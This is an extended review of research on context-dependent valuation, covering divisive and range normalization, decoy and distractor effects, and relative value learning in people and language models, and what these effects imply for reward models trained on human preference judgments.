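Normalization preserves the order of the options, so it changes choices only if noise can obscure a small difference in value. Suppose the two best options are worth 55 and 50, and the value of a third rises from 18 to 40. Divisive normalization without its constant divides each value by the sum of all three, so the gap between the best two shrinks from 5/123 (0.041) to 5/145 (0.034). Range normalization, which is supported mainly by studies of learning, divides by the difference between the highest and lowest values, so the gap grows from 5/37 (0.135) to 5/15 (0.333).

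If each encoded value has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 on the divisive scale, raising the third option from 18 to 40 lowers the chance of picking the better of the top two from 83 to 79 percent. If the standard deviation is 0.2 on the range scale, the same change raises that chance from 68 to 88 percent. The two theories therefore predict opposite effects from changing an option that nobody needs to choose. Both contradict the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

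### Conflicting results

In 2013, Louie, Khaw and Glimcher reported the effect that divisive normalization predicts. Monkeys working for juice and people choosing between snack foods picked the better of the top two options less reliably as the value of the third option increased.

A year later, Chau and co-workers found the opposite in a brain-imaging study of 21 people. Participants saw three rectangles whose colour and angle indicated the size and probability of a reward. A tenth of a second later, a coloured frame marked one as unavailable, and participants had about 1.5 seconds to choose between the other two. They chose more accurately when the unavailable rectangle was valuable. The researchers explained this with a model in which groups of neurons compete by inhibiting one another. A valuable third option adds to the inhibition, which slows the decision and makes it less affected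 by noise.

*Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making* (Gluth, Spektor and Rieskamp, 2018) repeated the rectangle task in four experiments with 147 people and found neither effect. As the third option's value rose, absolute accuracy, the share of all trials on which people chose the best option, fell. Relative accuracy, which counts only choices between the best two options, showed no reliable change, and only a change in relative accuracy would violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. For example, a person might choose the best option 70 times in 100 trials, the second-best 20 times and the unavailable third option 10 times by mistake. If a more valuable third option changes these numbers to 63, 18 and 19, absolute accuracy falls from 70 to 63 percent, but relative accuracy stays at 78 percent.

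Gluth and colleagues attribute the fall to attention. Eye tracking of 23 participants showed that they looked longer at a third option when it was valuable, and this accounted for the option's whole effect on absolute accuracy. Participants chose the unavailable option in 5.8 percent of trials under time pressure, compared with 0.9 percent when they had 6 seconds to decide. Gluth and colleagues also traced the 2014 result to an error in how its statistical analysis combined two variables, and the effect disappeared after they corrected it.

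In reply, Chau, Law and colleagues proposed in *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* (2020) that both effects are real and cancel out on average. In their model, a circuit with divisive normalization races against one with mutual inhibition, and whichever reaches its threshold first makes the choice. The model predicts that a valuable third option helps when the best two are close in value and hurts when they are far apart. They found this pattern across six experiments with 208 people.

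This evidence is uneven. Of the 208 participants, 147 came from Gluth's four experiments. In three of those experiments, Chau and colleagues did not find the pattern when they measured difficulty by the difference in expected reward. They found it when they switched to a measure based on how participants had weighed size and probability. The switch is defensible, since those participants did seem to weigh the two separately, but it came after a null result. In the 2014 data, the third option no longer had a significant overall effect ($p=0.49$), and the only remaining effect was one that depended on difficulty. The best support comes from 40 new participants in Hong Kong, who showed the benefit on hard trials ($p=0.004$) and the harm on easy ones ($p=0.002$) with the original measure of difficulty.

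If parietal cortex causes the harmful effect, disrupting that area should leave the helpful effect in place. Kohl, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making*, tested this on 31 people with magnetic pulses through the skull. On trials without pulses, the third option again helped hard choices and harmed easy ones. Pulses over the parietal target made the third option's influence more positive when that option appeared on the opposite side of space, which the stimulated area represents. Pulses over a nearby control site had no such effect. This is causal evidence, but the decisive interaction only just reached significance ($p=0.044$). The researchers also had too few trials to analyse easy and hard choices separately under stimulation, so they inferred the loss of the harmful effect from an average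 over both.

### Distortion before the choice

None of these experiments show when the distortion happens. A third option could distort the values of the other two at the moment of choice, or people could have learned distorted values beforehand. Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos distinguished between these possibilities by testing 30 people in a laboratory and 68 online.

Participants learned the values of three coloured coins, which appeared one at a time, three times each, with rewards shown as clouds of moving dots. The best coin was worth 55 or 50 dots, the second 5 fewer, and the third either 18 or 40. Participants then reported each coin's value on a slider before making 24 choices, half with all three coins on screen and half with only two. Each participant did this 48 times, with the colours reassigned.

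The slider reports were already distorted. People gave lower values to both of the better coins when the third was worth 40 instead of 18. Blurred memory would have raised those values, because blurred estimates drift towards the average, which is higher when the third coin is worth 40. The distortion was modest, though, and the average reports still correlated with the true values at 0.98 in the laboratory and 0.97 online.

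Keeping the third coin on screen made no detectable difference. People chose the best coin over the second-best about equally often with or without the third in view, and the third coin's influence on each person was nearly the same in both cases, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.92. A more valuable third coin made some people better at telling the top two apart and others worse, and the average effect on choices was close to zero.

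Neither standard theory fits this well. Divisive normalization predicts the lower reports but cannot explain the people who improved. The researchers' version of range normalization, which divides each value by the range, predicts higher reports. (If it first subtracted the lowest value, the best coin would stay at 1 and the second would drop from 0.865 to 0.667, which is closer to the reports but still wrong about the best coin.)

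Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos propose instead that people build values out of remembered pairwise comparisons:

$$R_i=\sum_{j\neq i}k_{ij}\,\frac{e^{v_i/\tau}}{e^{v_i/\tau}+e^{v_j/\tau}},$$

where $k_{ij}$ is the number of times a person mentally compares coins $i$ and $j$, and $\tau$ is now the amount of noise. The fraction is the Bradley-Terry formula, so a coin's value is its expected number of wins. Take coins worth 55 and 50, a noise level of 20 and 40 comparisons per pair. Raising the third coin from 18 to 40 lowers the best coin's wins from 57 to 50 and the second's from 51 to 42, which widens the gap from 6.3 to 7.2. If the person instead compares the top two 60 times, the best and third 40 times and the second and third only 20 times, both coins still lose wins, but the gap narrows from 25.4 to 22.2.

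This model fitted choices best for 53 percent of the laboratory participants and 65 percent of the online ones. It is more flexible than its rivals, and the same experiments motivated it, so it needs a test on new data. The evidence that distortion precedes choice is stronger, at least for three simple items that people can hold in memory.

It also suggests another explanation for the 2013 monkey results. The monkeys received a reward only for the option they picked and may have kept learning as they chose. If so, they would have picked the third option more often when it was good, had less practice with the top two, and made more errors choosing between them, even without normalization.

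### From encoding to training signals

The neural evidence makes it plausible that a judge's sense of an answer's quality depends partly on other answers, including ones no longer in view. But learning the worth of coloured coins is very different from assessing a medical explanation, and we cannot predict from these experiments how large the distortion would be in such assessments, or even its direction for a given judge.

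The brain's use of a relative code does not by itself show that a training signal should be relative. The inputs to the divisive formula, the $v_i$, are absolute values. Efficient coding is a theory of how to transmit these values through noisy cells with a limited firing rate, and it does not specify what the values should be or which behaviour should be reinforced. Louie, Glimcher and Webb describe context-dependent choices as departures from optimality that arise because biological circuits must work within such limits. A computer can store a reward of 500,000 alongside rewards of 15 and 30 without losing the difference between the smaller two. Developers may have other reasons to normalize rewards, such as keeping training stable, but those reasons have to be judged by their effects on the trained policy.

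## What happens when values learned in one context are used in another?

In the coin experiment by Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos, people had distorted the coins' values before they had to choose between them. Such a distortion may do no harm while an option appears with the same alternatives as during learning, but it should cause mistakes once the option appears with different ones. Psychologists check for this with a *transfer test*. People first learn by trial and error how rewarding several options are, seeing each one only in its own small set. The experimenter then offers choices between options that have never appeared together, usually without feedback, so people must rely on what they have already learned.

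### Why the learning phase hides the difference

In *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham (2017) had people choose between paired abstract symbols. Symbol A gave a reward 60 percent of the time and its partner B 10 percent, while C gave a reward 80 percent of the time and its partner D 70 percent. After every choice, people saw the outcomes for both symbols.

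An absolute learner would estimate each symbol's payout separately. A relative learner would estimate only the gap between the two symbols in a pair, which is 0.5 for A and B and 0.1 for C and D. Both would make the same choices in this phase, because the gap is enough to pick the better symbol in each pair. Shifting both payouts in a pair equally, such as lowering C and D by 0.3, would not change the choice between them, just as adding a constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the preferences Bradley-Terry predicts.

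The two learners choose differently the first time A is paired with C. The absolute learner compares A's 0.6 with C's 0.8 and chooses C. The relative learner chooses A because it learned that A was much better than its original partner, while C was only slightly better than its own. On their first choice between the two, people preferred A, the worse symbol ($p=0.0035$).

Confusion at the sudden change could explain random guessing, but not a consistent preference for the worse symbol. Two earlier experiments also suggest that people learn relative values. Two symbols each paid out 80 percent of the time, but one had been paired with a symbol that paid out 20 percent of the time and the other with one that paid out 60 percent. An absolute learner would have no preference between them, but people preferred the one with the weaker partner. The groups were small (21 to 30 people), and only the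 first choice after the change is clearly informative, because Klein and colleagues kept showing the payouts, so people could relearn the values.

The researchers also scanned 24 people's brains. Activity in the striatum, an area involved in learning from reward, rose with the difference between the chosen and unchosen payouts and fell with the difference people expected. They found no signal in the brain that looked suitable for updating absolute values.

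### Range normalization

A gap between partners is enough to describe a pair, but larger sets need a more general rule. *Range normalization* places each reward between the lowest and highest in its set:

$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}.$$

The worst option in every set gets 0 and the best gets 1, regardless of their rewards. Within a set, these values are shift-invariant and scale-invariant, like GRPO's normalized scores.

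Bavard and Palminteri tested this rule against divisive normalization in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (2023), with 500 people in eight experiments. In the basic version, 50 people learned about four sets of options. The options' average payoffs were 14 and 50 points in one set; 14, 32 and 50 in another; 14 and 86 in a third; and 14, 50 and 86 in the fourth. People chose from each set 45 times and saw what every option paid. The instructions gave the payoff range, 0 to 100, and the value of a point in money, so people could have used an absolute scale. The transfer test then offered every possible pair of the ten options, four times each.

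The table shows how the two rules value some of these options.

| Learned in the set | Option | Range normalization | Divisive normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 50 | 50 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 14, 32, 50 | 50 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 14, 50, 86 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 14, 86 | 86 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 14, 50, 86 | 86 | 1 | 0.57 |

People chose a 50-point option less often if it had been the middle option in the set where they learned it than if it had been the best. An absolute learner would value the option equally in both cases. Both kinds of normalization predict the difference, so this result does not favor either one.

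Varying the number of options can distinguish range normalization from divisive normalization. Adding a third option that falls between the other two increases the sum of the values but does not change the range. Divisive normalization therefore gives the best of three options a much lower value than the best of two. By the table's values, people should even prefer a 50-point option from a pair (0.78) to an 86-point option from a set of three (0.57). In fact, they chose the best options from sets of three slightly *more* often than those from pairs. Versions of the divisive rule with extra free parameters also failed to account for the choices. This result concerns rewards that people learn from experience, and divisive normalization may still apply when people choose between things they can already evaluate, such as snacks.

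Range normalization also mispredicted some choices. It gives the best option of every set the same value, but people chose the 86-point options more often than the 50-point ones, so they had kept some absolute information. Neither rule predicted the slight advantage of the best options from sets of three. Both rules also place the middle option halfway between the worst and the best, but people chose it almost as rarely as the worst. Bavard and Palminteri fitted this pattern, without explaining it, by raising the normalized reward to a power that averaged about 3 across people. A middle option then counts for $0.5^3$, or about 0.13, instead of 0.5.

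The fits to individual choices confirm that range normalization was better than the other two rules, but it was not much better than guessing. The researchers fitted each rule to each person's learning phase and calculated how probable it made that person's 180 transfer choices. The average log-likelihood, where higher is better, was −275 for absolute values, −143 for divisive normalization and −117 for range normalization. Guessing would score $180\ln 0.5$, or −125. Only the version with the added power, at −98, did much better than guessing.

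People also rated every option by itself on a slider from 0 to 100, but these ratings did not recover the options' absolute values. Ratings of the 50-point options depended on each option's position in its original set. When the researchers simulated people who always chose the option they had rated higher, the simulated choices almost exactly reproduced the real pattern of transfer choices (rank correlation of 0.99 across the ten options).

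### Easier learning, worse transfer

Relative values can still be useful during learning, as Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) found in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*. Their 60 participants learned about pairs of symbols in which one symbol paid out 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent. The prize was €1 in one pair and 10 cents in another, and two other pairs involved losses of the same sizes.

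When the prize was €1, the better symbol was worth 50 cents more on average than the other symbol in its pair. When the prize was 10 cents, it was worth only 5 cents more. Suppose a person picks the better symbol with probability $\sigma(d/0.15)$, where $d$ is the difference in euros. The person then picks correctly 97 percent of the time for the €1 pair and 58 percent of the time for the 10-cent pair. If the person first divides each reward by the size of the prize, $d$ is 0.5 for both pairs, and the success rate is 97 percent for both.

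The same rescaling causes errors in transfer tests. A symbol that wins 10 cents three times in four is worth 7.5 cents on average, and one that wins €1 one time in four is worth 25 cents. People chose the first in 71 percent of the transfer trials in which it appeared and the second in only 41 percent. They even tended to prefer a symbol that lost 10 cents one time in four to one that won 10 cents one time in four.

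Neither purely absolute nor purely relative values reproduced these choices. The best model was a hybrid,

$$R=\omega R_{\text{rel}}+(1-\omega)R_{\text{abs}},$$

in which $\omega$ is the weight on relative value. It averaged 0.50, though a much smaller weight can reverse a preference. The relative values of the two symbols above are 0.75 and 0.25, so their hybrid values are $0.75\omega+0.075(1-\omega)$ and 0.25. The worse symbol comes out ahead once $\omega$ exceeds 0.26.

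People with a higher $\omega$ did better on the 10-cent pairs during learning, where this weight accounted for 19 percent of the variation between people, and worse on the transfer test, where it accounted for 42 percent. These correlations probably overstate the trade-off, because the researchers estimated $\omega$ from the participants' own choices.

More information about the alternatives made people's values more relative, even though it would have helped an absolute learner too. The average weight was 0.34 in a group that saw only the chosen symbol's result, and 0.58 in a group that saw both results on half of the trials. Relative values also described people's choices better late in learning than early on.

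The experiment also shows why a transfer test is necessary. Economists often assume that satisfaction grows more slowly than money, so €1 feels less than ten times as good as 10 cents. A model with this assumption predicted performance in the learning phase as well as the hybrid did, but it could not explain why people later preferred some losses to gains.

### Rescaled values, goals or habits

A preference for the best option of a poor set does not prove that people rescale rewards. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, propose that reaching a goal is rewarding in itself. In their model, the learner's reward is

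$$R=\omega g+(1-\omega)r,$$

where $r$ is the payoff and $g$ is 1 if the person picked the best available option and 0 otherwise. For the pairs in Bavard's 2018 experiment, this is mathematically the same as the hybrid model, so those data cannot show which psychological story is right.

Molinaro and Collins therefore designed an experiment with two sets of three options, worth 14, 50 and 86 points in each set. People chose among all three options in some trials and between two in others. In the pairs, the first set's middle option appeared only with the 14-point option, and the second set's only with the 86-point option. Range normalization gives both middle options a value of 0.5. The goal model gives the first a higher value, because people who chose it had often made the best choice available. When people chose between the two middle options, they picked the first 76 percent of the time.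 They also rated it at 56 points on average, compared with 39 for the second.

Range normalization could explain this if people treated each pair as a separate set, since the first middle option would then be the best of its pair and the second the worst. To discourage this, the researchers ran a version that kept all three options and their payoffs on screen even when people could choose only two, and the preference remained. The two models were closer in how well they fit older data. In a 2021 experiment by Bavard's group with 800 people, the goal model best described 34 percent of participants and range normalization 19 percent. On the 2018 data, range normalization was slightly ahead, at 52 percent to the goal model's 45 percent.

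Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, offer a simpler explanation: people repeat what they have done before. Their model learns absolute values, $Q$, but adds a habit strength, $H$, to each option's value at the moment of choice. Each choice in a set changes the habits by

$$H_{\text{chosen}}\leftarrow H_{\text{chosen}}+\eta(1-H_{\text{chosen}}),\qquad H_{\text{other}}\leftarrow H_{\text{other}}-\eta H_{\text{other}},$$

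where $\eta$ sets how fast habits form. In Klein's experiment, A was obviously better than B, so people could settle on it early. C was hard to tell from D, so they would have switched more. A then had the stronger habit when it met C, even if people knew both payouts correctly.

To separate habit from relative value, Wagner and colleagues showed people one pair of symbols 50 times and another 30 times. The better symbol in each pair gave a reward 70 percent of the time. Its partner gave one 50 percent of the time in the frequent pair and 40 percent in the rare pair, so relative value favoured the better symbol of the rare pair. Only 29 percent of the 49 people chose that symbol when the two better symbols were first shown together. In similar tasks that showed both pairs equally often, 73 percent had chosen the symbol with the weaker partner. Habit is not the only possible cause of the reversal,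 because the extra trials also gave people more feedback about the frequent pair. However, a model with absolute values and no habit fitted the choices worse.

Across 15 datasets with about 700 people, the habit model fitted best in 12 and second best in the other three. It fitted Klein's data better than relative learning did, although Klein and colleagues had tested whether people preferred the symbols they had chosen more often and found no reliable effect. Habit can also explain the result of Molinaro and Collins. The first middle option was the right choice whenever it appeared with the 14-point option, while the second was never the right choice, so people had much more practice choosing the first.

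Wagner and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to options they had chosen more often, even when the options were equal in value ($r=0.43$). This is harder to explain by habit alone, because in the model habit affects only the choice and leaves the learned value unbiased. Either habit also affects judgments of value, or something else raises both an option's rating and how often people choose it.

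The other finding comes from two of Bavard and Palminteri's experiments, with 200 people. In some sets, the researchers made the best option unavailable on half or three quarters of the trials, so people chose the middle option far more often. People later valued that option more highly, as a habit account would predict. On that account, the choices made with the best option unavailable should have built the habit, but Wagner's model fitted these data better when those choices did not strengthen it.

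Hayes and Touchard (2026), in *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data*, use a hybrid model of value that combines a reward's position in the range of the whole experiment with its position in the range of the current trial. Even the first of these depends on the experiment's other rewards, so it is absolute only within that experiment.

Hayes and Touchard fitted the model to data from 50 people who had learned four pairs of options. The transfer test included choices such as 18 points, formerly the better of a pair, against 21 points, formerly the worse. The weights on the current trial's range fell into two clusters. Most people relied heavily on the range, but some formed values that were close to absolute. A group's average weight can therefore be near one half, as in the 2018 experiment, even if few of its members have a weight near one half. Eye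 tracking showed that people were also more likely to choose the option they had looked at longer, even after accounting for its value. None of the eight models they compared included habit, so their results do not answer Wagner's challenge.

How to correct the bias depends on its cause. If people rescale rewards as they learn, the absolute values may be lost, and only new experience can restore them. If habit distorts the choice, people may still have the absolute values, and a better question might elicit them. The ratings favour the first explanation, because in all three research groups' experiments they partly reflected how people had learned about the options.

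### The same bias in language models

Language models have made similar mistakes when they learned from results listed in a prompt. This is called *in-context learning*. The model's parameters do not change, so any bias comes from how it uses the prompt. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, turned five experiments on people, including those of Bavard's group, into slot-machine games and tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral on them. Each prompt listed the earlier payoffs of all the machines and asked the model to pick one. Half of the runs listed the payoffs neutrally, and the other half added explicit comparisons between the payoffs in each round.

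A model could work out everything in the comparisons from the list. The comparisons still raised the share of correct choices from 74.6 to 81.5 percent during learning, but lowered it from 77.1 to 73.4 percent on the transfer test. In one game, a player who always chose the machine with the higher average payoff would pick the one that had been better in its original pair 62.5 percent of the time. The models picked the one that had been better in its original pair 72 percent of the time with the neutral list and 93 percent with the comparisons.

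With the neutral list, the bias was significant in only two of the five games. In a hybrid model like Bavard's, relative value had an average weight of 0.13 with the neutral list and 0.26 with the comparisons.

At least some of the bias arises without training on human preferences. Hayes and colleagues also tested Gemma 7B, a model trained only to predict text. It picked the machine that had been better in its pair 61 percent of the time with the neutral list, which is close to the ideal rate, and 91 percent with the comparisons. In the model's final hidden layer, differences in relative value predicted the activity of 3 percent of the 3,072 units with the neutral list and 72 percent with the comparisons. For differences in absolute value, the share fell from 19 to 2 percent.

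Unlike people in a transfer test, who have no list of outcomes to consult, the models still had the absolute information in the prompt and could use it when asked. In earlier work by the same researchers, telling models to estimate each machine's expected payoff before choosing almost eliminated the bias.

These experiments date from spring 2024, and the models are now several generations old. The journal version, *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (2025), reports the same kind of bias. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) found that language models explored alternatives much more when rewards were negative than when equivalent rewards were positive. The researchers attribute this to models expecting rewards on the scale that is usual in their training text. That reference point would come from outside the experiment, unlike the local comparisons in the slot machine games. But the study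 did not move options between sets, so it cannot show whether newer models would still fail a transfer test.

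## Do irrelevant alternatives change judgments and the rewards learned from them?

The distractor experiments described earlier mostly varied the value of a third option. Many choices also require people to trade off qualities, as when one answer to a prompt is more accurate and another is easier to read. In such choices, adding an option that almost nobody wants can change which of the others people prefer.

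*Deviations of rational choice* (Kruis, Maris and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which Simonson and Tversky offered one group of people either $6 or a nice pen. 64 percent took the money and 36 percent took the pen. A second group could also choose a plain pen. Only 2 percent did, but the share choosing the nice pen rose to 46 percent and the share choosing the money fell to 52 percent. Psychologists call this the *decoy effect*, or attraction effect. The plain pen is the decoy because it is clearly worse than the nice pen (the target) but not clearly worse than the money (the competitor).

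The result violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that

$$\frac{P(x\mid S)}{P(y\mid S)}=\frac{P(x\mid S')}{P(y\mid S')}$$

for any two sets of options $S$ and $S'$ that both contain $x$ and $y$. Here the ratio of nice pens to money rose from 0.56 to 0.88. If it had stayed at 0.56, the 2 percent who chose the plain pen would have left about 35 percent for the nice pen and 63 percent for the money. The result also violates a weaker principle, *regularity*, which says that adding an option can never make people more likely to choose one of the others.

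People can violate independence for sensible reasons too. In a thought experiment by the economist Debreu, someone chooses a Debussy recording over a Beethoven recording 60 percent of the time. They are then also offered a second recording of the same Beethoven symphony, by the same orchestra under another conductor. Independence implies that they now choose Debussy only 43 percent of the time (3/7), as if a second conductor made Beethoven more appealing. More plausibly, Debussy keeps its 60 percent and the two Beethoven recordings share the rest. Kruis and colleagues report that experiments have confirmed this *similarity effect*.

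### How robust is the decoy effect?

The average effect of an irrelevant alternative on people's choices can be small. In *Attraction to similar options*, Izakson, Zeevi and Levy (2020) found pairs of gambles that each participant liked about equally, one with a better chance of winning and the other with a larger prize. They then added a decoy that resembled one of the gambles, the target, but had a smaller prize or a lower chance of winning. The 38 participants chose the target 52 percent of the time, and 81 people in a preregistered replication chose it 53 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the decoy had no effect.

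Individuals varied widely around these averages. In the first experiment, individual rates ranged from 38 to 68 percent. Across both experiments, 24 of the 119 people differed significantly from 50 percent, when about six would do so by chance. Five of the 24 chose the target less often than the competitor, which researchers call the repulsion effect. Kruis and colleagues illustrate how this might happen with a choice between an orange and a candy bar. Adding a clementine that is starting to go mouldy could remind people that citrus fruit spoils, making the candy bar more attractive.

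A decoy also seems to matter less when the target and competitor differ more in value. Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, used gambles with expected values between 8 and 17 points. They found a decoy effect when the target and competitor had equal expected values or differed by 3 points, but no significant effect when they differed by 6 or 9. The result at 3 points depended on excluding five people who often chose the decoy itself. Decoys can therefore lead people to choose a worse option, but there is little evidence that this happens when the option is much worse.

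Frederick, Lee and Baskin have questioned whether the effect exists outside stylized experiments. Farmer and colleagues summarize their argument as follows: the effect may occur only when options are described by numbers, because pictures of products and pie charts of gambles did not produce it. Farmer's first experiment is evidence against a strict version of this claim, since it found the effect with chances and prizes shown as grids of coloured squares.

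In *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025) propose that many failed experiments used the wrong kind of decoy. Suppose people must pick the largest rectangle. The target is 10 units wide and 5 high, the competitor is 5 wide and 10 high, and the decoy is 10 wide and 4 high. The decoy has an area of 40 and the other two each have an area of 50, so it is equally inferior to both. It looks like a proper decoy only when width and height are considered separately, because it is wider than the competitor.

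Rath and colleagues propose that people compare options in pairs and favour the one with the most wins. A decoy that clearly loses to the target but roughly ties with the competitor gives only the target an extra win, whereas a decoy that loses to both helps both equally. In their experiments, star-shaped figures whose decoys were much easier to tell from the target than from the competitor produced a reliable decoy effect. Rectangles in the same triangular layout produced none on average. This comparison is imperfect because people judged area for the rectangles and a different quantity for the stars. Rath and colleagues also use the theory to explain why an earlier study with films found no effect, since its decoys were rated much lower than both other films. They offered that explanation after the fact and did not test films themselves.

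People's experience with decoys also matters. In *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness*, Forsgren, Mandl and Karreskog Rehbinder (2025) had 302 people repeatedly choose among three shapes, each with a price, and earn the chosen shape's area minus its price. After each choice, people saw what all three shapes would have earned. The researchers varied how often the shape with a decoy was the best one. In 12 test trials, that shape was equally likely to be best or second best. According to the fitted line, people chose it 48 percent of the time if it had never been the best before and 61 percent if it always had. Part of the apparent bias may therefore come from learning how often the option with a decoy is best.

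Familiarity with the options does not necessarily remove the effect. *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice* (Liu and Trueblood) reports an experiment in which online workers chose between counting jobs that differed in difficulty and length, and in some parts had to do the job they chose. After they had tried the jobs, extra options still affected their choices, but in the opposite direction to the standard effect. Choosing a counting job is more like paid annotation than choosing a pen is, but none of these experiments asked people to judge long written answers, so we cannot tell whether adding a slightly worse version of an answer would make people judge the original more or less favorably.

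### Can a decoy affect a reward model?

A judge who sees only two answers has no third answer on the screen to act as a decoy, although memories of earlier answers may still influence the judgment. Some developers instead ask judges to rank several answers or choose the best one, so some of those answers could act as decoys.

To fit a reward model to a choice among several answers, developers can extend the Bradley-Terry formula:

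$$P(y\mid S)=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'\in S}e^{r(y')}}.$$

The difference in reward between two options is the log of the ratio of their choice rates, as with pairs. The nice pen's reward minus the money's is −0.58 in the first group and −0.12 in the second, so the plain pen raises the nice pen's relative reward by 0.45. An effect like the one Izakson and colleagues found, a rise from 50 to 53 percent, would raise it by only 0.12.

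Small errors of this kind would largely cancel out if decoys favoured different kinds of answers equally often, but not if the policy's tendencies determined which answers had decoys. Suppose a policy usually writes detailed answers, so a typical set contains a good detailed answer, a careless detailed one and a good short one. The careless answer is clearly worse than the good detailed one but harder to compare with the short one. If judges show the standard decoy effect, the reward model will overvalue detail across many prompts.

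A choice model can represent such effects explicitly. In *DeepHalo*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an option's utility depend on the other options present, and separate this dependence into parts:

$$u_j(S)=v_j(\varnothing)+\sum_{k}v_j(\{k\})+\sum_{k,l}v_j(\{k,l\})+\cdots$$

The first term is the utility of option $j$ regardless of context. Each term in the first sum is the effect of one other option, and each term in the second is the joint effect of a pair. A decoy $k$ has a positive effect on its target $j$, so $v_j(\{k\})>0$, while a near-duplicate of $j$ has a negative effect. The pair terms can represent the *compromise effect*, in which an option becomes more popular when it lies between two extremes. In an example from Kruis and colleagues, people chose a cheap camera and a mid-priced one about equally often. When the options also included an expensive camera, half chose the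 mid-priced one and a quarter chose each of the others.

DeepHalo is a neural network that builds these terms layer by layer. Each layer averages information about all the options and uses the average to adjust the representation of each one. One layer can capture the effects of single options, two layers can also capture the effects of pairs, and so on. A developer can therefore limit the complexity of the context effects by using fewer layers. Zhang and colleagues report that the network predicts choices at least as well as the best existing models.

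Training such a model on judges' choices and keeping only $v_j(\varnothing)$ would not guarantee a reward free of context effects, because the choices do not determine that term without further assumptions. The pen data fit equally well whether the plain pen raises the nice pen's utility by 0.45 or lowers the money's utility by 0.45. Kruis and colleagues make a similar point with their own model, in which either a positive link between the two pens or a negative link between the plain pen and the money reproduces the result. Further choices could distinguish the two explanations. If people who had already taken the nice pen could choose again, the first predicts that 33 percent would take the plain pen, while the second predicts that over 90 percent would take the money.

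### When good answers split the vote

A reward model can also go wrong when a set contains near-duplicate answers, because judges who like that kind of answer split their choices among the duplicates and the model does not account for this. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two kinds of answers. Sixty percent of judges prefer the first kind and 40 percent prefer the second, and judges are indifferent between answers of their preferred kind. If a set contains two answers of the first kind and one of the second, the first two each receive 30 percent of the choices and the third receives 40 percent. The formula above then gives the third answer a reward that is $\ln(0.4/0.3)$, or 0.29, higher than the others. Training on this reward pushes the policy towards the kind of answer that most people do not want.

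Xu and colleagues call this a perverse incentive, and it gets worse as the policy improves. Let $q$ be the share of the policy's answers that are of the popular kind, and $n$ the number of answers each judge sees. In sets that contain both kinds, the popular kind makes up an average share of

$$F=\frac{q-q^n}{1-q^n-(1-q)^n}.$$

The reward model scores the unpopular kind higher if the share of judges who prefer the popular kind is below $F$. With $q=0.8$ and $n=4$, $F$ is 0.66, so a 60 percent majority is not enough for the popular kind to score higher. A pair that contains both kinds has one answer of each, so with $n=2$, $F$ is always 0.5 and any majority is enough.

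They tested this with the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give concise answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also judged the answers, with instructions to prefer informative ones 70 percent of the time and concise ones 30 percent. They trained one reward model on pairs with one answer from each model, and another on sets with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. The judge chose a GPT-4 answer about 70 percent of the time in both cases, so the extra answers did not noticeably change its preference between the two kinds. Yet on new pairs, the first reward model agreed with the judge about 70 percent of the time and the second less than half the time. The test used only one question, and they chose the three-to-one ratio to produce the problem, but the result shows that a real network can make this error.

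The researchers suggest that converting each choice from a larger set into several pairwise choices might help, but this depends on what the judge reports. Suppose the judge picks only a favourite, and the developer records that it beat each of the others. In the example with three answers, the first answer then beats the third in 30 percent of cases and loses to it in 40 percent, which gives the same wrong reward gap of 0.29. A full ranking solves this problem, because the 60 percent who prefer the first kind of answer rank both answers of that kind above the third. It does not prevent decoy effects, because the judge still sees all the answers together.

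Some other training methods fail even when judges compare only two answers at a time. *Inclusive learning*, which aims to reproduce the diversity of people's preferences, uses as its reward the log of the policy's probability of writing an answer. Suppose there are 10 ways to phrase an idea that 60 percent of people prefer and 100 ways to phrase a competing idea. To match the judges' choices, each phrasing of the first idea must be 1.5 times as probable as each phrasing of the second. The policy then expresses the preferred idea only $15/(15+100)$, or 13 percent, of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because a long message can be phrased in more ways.

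They concede that the flaw is "not pronounced" in the standard method, which fits a reward model to pairs of answers and then trains a policy on its scores. This is true in their example, where only the difference between two kinds of answers matters. With three or more kinds, irrelevant alternatives can change the result even when judges see only two answers at a time.

### Reversals from pairwise comparisons

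Suppose 55 percent of judges rank answer A above B and B above C, while the other 45 percent rank B above C and C above A. Every judge is consistent, and adding C would not change any judge's preference between A and B. If judges compare only A and B, A wins 55 percent of the time, and Bradley-Terry gives it a reward 0.20 higher than B's.

Now add C, and let judges compare each pair equally often:

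| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

With C's reward set to zero, Bradley-Terry gives A a reward of about 0.99 and B about 1.52. It now predicts that 63 percent of judges prefer B to A, although 55 percent actually prefer A to B. This reversal relies only on disagreement between judges, whereas the earlier example relied on judges who overlooked faults.

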